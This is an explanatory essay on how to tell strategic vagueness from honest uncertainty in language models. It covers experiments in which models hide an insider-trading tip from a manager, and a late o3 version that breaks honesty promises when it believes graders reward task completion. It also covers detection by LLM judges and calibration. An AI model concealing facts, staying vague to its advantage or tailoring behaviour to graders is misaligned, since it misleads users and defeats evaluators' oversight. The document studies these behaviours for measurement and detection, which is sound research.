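If the grader ignores the hedge, the hedge is cheap talk and the sender may use it or not. If the grader excuses hedged mistakes, the sender adds "probably" to every claim they aren't certain of, so readers learn almost nothing from it about how sure the sender is. Raters who simply like cautious wording would have much the same effect. Only the last rule gives the sender a reason to hedge when moderately sure and speak plainly when confident.

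A scoring rule can also discourage guessing without encouraging useful hedges. In AA-Omniscience's main score, a partial answer counts neither for nor against a model. A model that knows only the decade of an event therefore gains nothing by naming it instead of saying "I don't know", and it risks a penalty if the grader marks the decade wrong.

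## How to tell strategic vagueness from honest uncertainty

An adviser who tells a client that "results may vary" might have no idea how a fund will do, or might have a good idea and prefer not to say. The wording is the same in both cases, so reading it more closely won't show which is true. To be more precise, the first adviser would need more information, and the second would need a reason to share what they know.

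An honest adviser becomes more precise as they learn more. In models of strategic vagueness, precision also depends on the sender's bias, how receivers interpret messages, or the penalty for a plain statement. This suggests testing for strategic vagueness by changing only the payoff or the audience while holding the sender's knowledge fixed. If the precision of the message changes, the vagueness is strategic.

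Honest speakers also adapt to their listeners, as when a doctor gives a colleague an exact figure and a patient a rough one. A test for strategic vagueness that changes the audience should therefore change what the sender can gain, but not what the listener needs or can understand. An unsure sender may also become vaguer when mistakes have worse consequences, without wishing to mislead anyone, so it is safest to test senders on facts they know for certain.

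### A test for a language model

Suppose researchers ask a model to play a fund adviser. The prompt contains last year's result, and a client asks how the fund did. The researchers vary four things and run every combination many times.

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| The adviser's bonus | For punctual paperwork; for a larger investment by the client; for a smaller one |
| The client | Will see the accounts before investing; will never see them |
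| The result | A loss of 8 percent; a gain of 8 percent |
| The adviser's knowledge | The exact figure; a provisional estimate with a wide margin |

To measure precision, they show each answer to readers who know nothing else about the fund and ask them what range the result probably falls in. A wider range means a vaguer answer. This method works for numbers, ranges and phrases such as "a weak year", and so avoids the kind of reading error that Hasani Balyani and colleagues had to correct.

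| Finding | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model is less precise only when it has an estimate | Its vagueness reports uncertainty |
| It is vaguer about losses when paid for a larger investment, and about gains when paid for a smaller one | It blurs news that would reduce its bonus, as senders do with credulous receivers |
| The reverse of that pattern | It is most precise when speaking against its own interest, as in a partition equilibrium |
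| It is vaguer about losses whatever the bonus | Tact or a habit from training, which this test can't tell apart |

The case that the vagueness is strategic would be stronger if the bonus had an effect only when the client would never see the accounts, because vagueness achieves little with a client who is about to learn the figure.

The bonus for paperwork controls for the possibility that the mention of money alone makes a model cautious. The researchers should also check that the model can state the result and say which investment would earn the larger bonus. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fixes the facts in a similar way. Its prompts state how much a speaker liked a cake, from one to five stars, and change only whether the speaker wants to be informative or kind. But those prompts tell the model what to aim for, whereas a bonus leaves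 it to work out whether being vague would be to its advantage.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested concealment in a similar way. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether it had received non-public information, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the answer that hid the tip. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager didn't know about it than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. The manager's knowledge therefore affected the models' preferences even when concealment brought no financial gain.

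The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive framing and 8 points with negative framing. For Qwen, it was 25 points and 1 point. A researcher who tested only one wording could therefore have found a large effect or almost none.

Shkolnikov's attempt to vary the payoff was inconclusive because checks suggested the models had not reliably registered what concealment would earn. In an exploratory comparison, telling them to maximise returns made them conceal slightly more, even when concealment would lose the gains. A model can evidently react to the mention of a goal without acting to achieve it, so the proposed test includes a bonus for a smaller investment.

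Putting a fact in the prompt is a more reliable way to establish that a model knew it than asking the model afterwards. When Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread across all ten, because they had not chosen one before being asked. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

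A capable model may also recognise a payoff in a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing the model's beliefs before the test. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards. A late version broke a promise of honesty in order to finish a task 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

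The comparison is between the two copies rather than with the original model, because both sets of documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in the model's behaviour. Researchers could study vagueness the same way, by teaching one copy that graders reward definite answers and the other that graders reward cautious ones.

### Asking another model to spot it

An auditor who has only a model's finished answers can't rerun the model with different payoffs, but can ask another language model to label the answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works for ten kinds of hidden intention, including strategic vagueness. They define it as ambiguous or overly cautious language, such as "some experts believe" or "it depends", that serves to preserve deniability, avoid accountability and steer interpretation without making claims that anyone could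 prove false.

The judges received about 410 answers, half of them deliberately vague. In one version of the test, the judge read a description of strategic vagueness. In the other, it had to say whether an answer contained any hidden manipulation.

| Judge | Caught / wrongly flagged, with description | Caught / wrongly flagged, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% / 0.5% | 4% / 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% / 0% | 0.5% / 0% |
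| o3 | 49% / 0% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88% / 0.5% | 88% / 29% |

Without the description, three of the judges missed nearly everything, while Claude Opus 4 flagged more than a quarter of the ordinary answers. The newer GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4.1. Seeing descriptions of all ten categories at once helped GPT-4.1, which caught 59 percent, but GPT-5.4 still caught only 3 percent.

People also found the category difficult. Agreement among three annotators was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, compared with at least 0.83 for seven of the other nine categories. Their majority verdict was still right for all 40 answers in the sample.

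Even the best of these results concerns an easier problem than the one in this section. The comparison answers were normal replies on other subjects, not honest expressions of doubt, so a judge could succeed just by noticing that an answer was vague. In one of the study's examples, a small Qwen model's answer to whether capital punishment deters crime was that some studies suggest it does, others find no clear relationship and some suggest it increases crime. Srivastav and colleagues classify this as strategic vagueness, but it could also be a fair summary of conflicting research.

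### When most alarms are false

Half the answers in that test were vague on purpose. If strategic vagueness is rare in ordinary use, most of the answers flagged by even a good detector will be false alarms.

Suppose 1 answer in 100 is strategically vague, and a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are strategic and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 percent. In general, if π is the share of strategic answers, the share of correct alarms is

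catch rate × π / [catch rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)]

| Share of answers that are strategic | Share of this detector's alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1 answer in 100 is strategic, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 percent of the other answers for half of its alarms to be correct. Catching every strategic answer would barely help, since it would add only ten correct alarms to the 585.

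By the same formula, at this prevalence, about 61 percent of GPT-4.1's alarms would be correct with the description, and about 3 percent of Claude Opus 4's without it. The GPT-4.1 figure is uncertain because its false-alarm rate is based on one mistake in about 205 answers. If the true false-alarm rate were 2 percent, only 28 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A detector that can't identify individual cases may still help compare how often a model is strategically vague under different payoffs. In the example, the detector flags 5.85 percent of all answers, but it would flag 5 percent if the same model had no motive to be vague. The true share of 1 percent is that difference, 0.85 points, divided by the 85-point gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. This calculation assumes that both rates stay the same when the payoff changes, and it needs a lot of data. With 10,000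 answers in each condition, the difference would be between two and three times its standard error.

### What a model says and what its probabilities imply

A hedge should reflect doubt, so another approach is to compare a model's wording with some internal measure of its confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) did this in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* for 23 versions of open models in seven languages. They measured confidence in four ways: the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, how often it repeated that answer in ten attempts, the percentage it stated and the hedging phrase it used. They converted the phrases to numbers by asking people how confident each phrase made the model sound.

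They then compared confidence with accuracy. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when it expresses 80 percent confidence, the gap is 0.20, and the *calibration error* is the average of such gaps. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities had the smallest error, followed by repeated answers, hedging phrases and stated percentages. When the models also had to express their confidence in words, the average error of the internal probabilities rose from 0.11 to 0.28. Asking a model to hedge can thus distort the internal probabilities that a researcher wants to compare with the hedge.

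Internal probabilities are a worse guide when a model writes a free answer. A low probability may then mean only that the model could have worded the same fact in many ways. In a smaller check of free answers, the error was 0.537 for internal probabilities and 0.490 for hedging phrases. This is a serious limitation because most real hedges occur in free answers.

Hedging phrases are also imprecise. On average, readers gave each phrase a range of confidence 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers also read more confidence into the weakest phrases than English speakers did. A small mismatch between a model's probability and its wording may therefore not be a sign of strategic vagueness.

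These results extend earlier research, mostly in English. According to Terranova and colleagues, Yona and others found in 2024 that models' hedges don't reliably reflect their internal confidence, and Tao and others found in 2025 that hedges are often better calibrated than stated percentages. Tian and others suggested in 2023 that training on preferences can harm calibration because scoring models give confident answers higher scores. In the new study, training models to follow instructions improved the calibration of their hedges and stated percentages. It also made their internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but less well calibrated.

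The models in these tests had no stated reason to be vague, yet their words still didn't match their probabilities, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of strategy. The same applies to the index of indifference to truth from the shop experiment, which compares a model's yes-or-no claims with its probabilities. A mismatch becomes evidence of strategy if a model hedges more when hedging is to its advantage, while its internal confidence stays the same.

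### Classifying politicians' answers

Political interviews contain far more evasion than the 1 percent in the base-rate example. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, cite research by Peter Bull in which politicians gave explicit answers to only 39 to 46 percent of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70 to 89 percent for other people. They organised a competition to detect evasion automatically, using 3,445 questions and answers from interviews with four US presidents. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one of the entries, sets out the categories:

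| Clarity | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, dodging, deflection, partial |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification |

*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59 percent of answers in the training data were ambivalent, 31 percent were clear replies and 10 percent were clear non-replies. The organisers scored entries by macro-F1, which is high only if a program finds most cases in every category, even rare ones, and seldom applies a label wrongly. On 237 new questions, the best entry scored 0.89 out of 1 for clarity and 0.68 for the type of answer.

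Clarity is easier to judge than an answer's type, partly because a program that confuses dodging with deflection can still correctly label the answer ambivalent. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) describes the system that came third for clarity. Of that system's mistakes about type, 58.5 percent left the clarity label unchanged. Most of its remaining errors confused clear replies with ambivalent ones, a distinction on which people also disagree. On the development data, its error rate was 11 percent where the annotators had been unanimous and 33 percent where they had split.

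These programs are fairly good at detecting when a politician has not answered, but their labels don't show why. A president who claims ignorance may not know the answer. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating the labels as verdicts on honesty or intent. Bull's comparison of politicians with other guests doesn't establish the reason either, because the two groups differ in what they know and what interviewers ask them. Comparing one politician's answers to the same question before and after an election would give stronger evidence, provided the politician had learned nothing relevant in between.

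### Does strategy require intention?

Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, but only by chance, not because of the effect the denial would have. Shkolnikov therefore reserves the word "deceit" for cases where a system intends to mislead someone in order to achieve an objective. Park and others use a broader definition that covers any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals.

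Vagueness can be strategic without being intentional. The learning programs in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations had no concept of a listener, yet their messages became coarser as the conflict of interest grew, because of the payoffs that the receiver's actions produced. We can reasonably call a model's vagueness strategic if the model would have been more precise had receivers responded differently, in the conversation or during training.

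Changing the payoff stated in a prompt can reveal only whether a model's vagueness depends on that stated payoff. If raters' responses have taught a model to soften every answer, it may do so whatever payoff the prompt states. To find that cause, researchers have to change the ratings and train the model again. Some vague habits may not be strategic. For example, a model may have picked up "results may vary" from advertisements without having the advertisers' motive for using the phrase.

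It is even harder to show that a strategy originated in the model. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave the trading system a reason to hide the tip with prompts that also told it how. Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even without a tactic in the prompt, a model may have learned one from its training text. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that has traced a deceptive objective to the model itself.

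A receiver can correct for vagueness without knowing whether it is strategic, by learning how the messages vary with the facts and the payoffs. But developers need to know whether a model's vagueness is a fixed habit or a response to incentives. A fixed habit will show up in tests, but a model that adapts to what it believes graders reward, as the late version of o3 did, could be precise when it expects a grader to value precision and vague the rest of the time.
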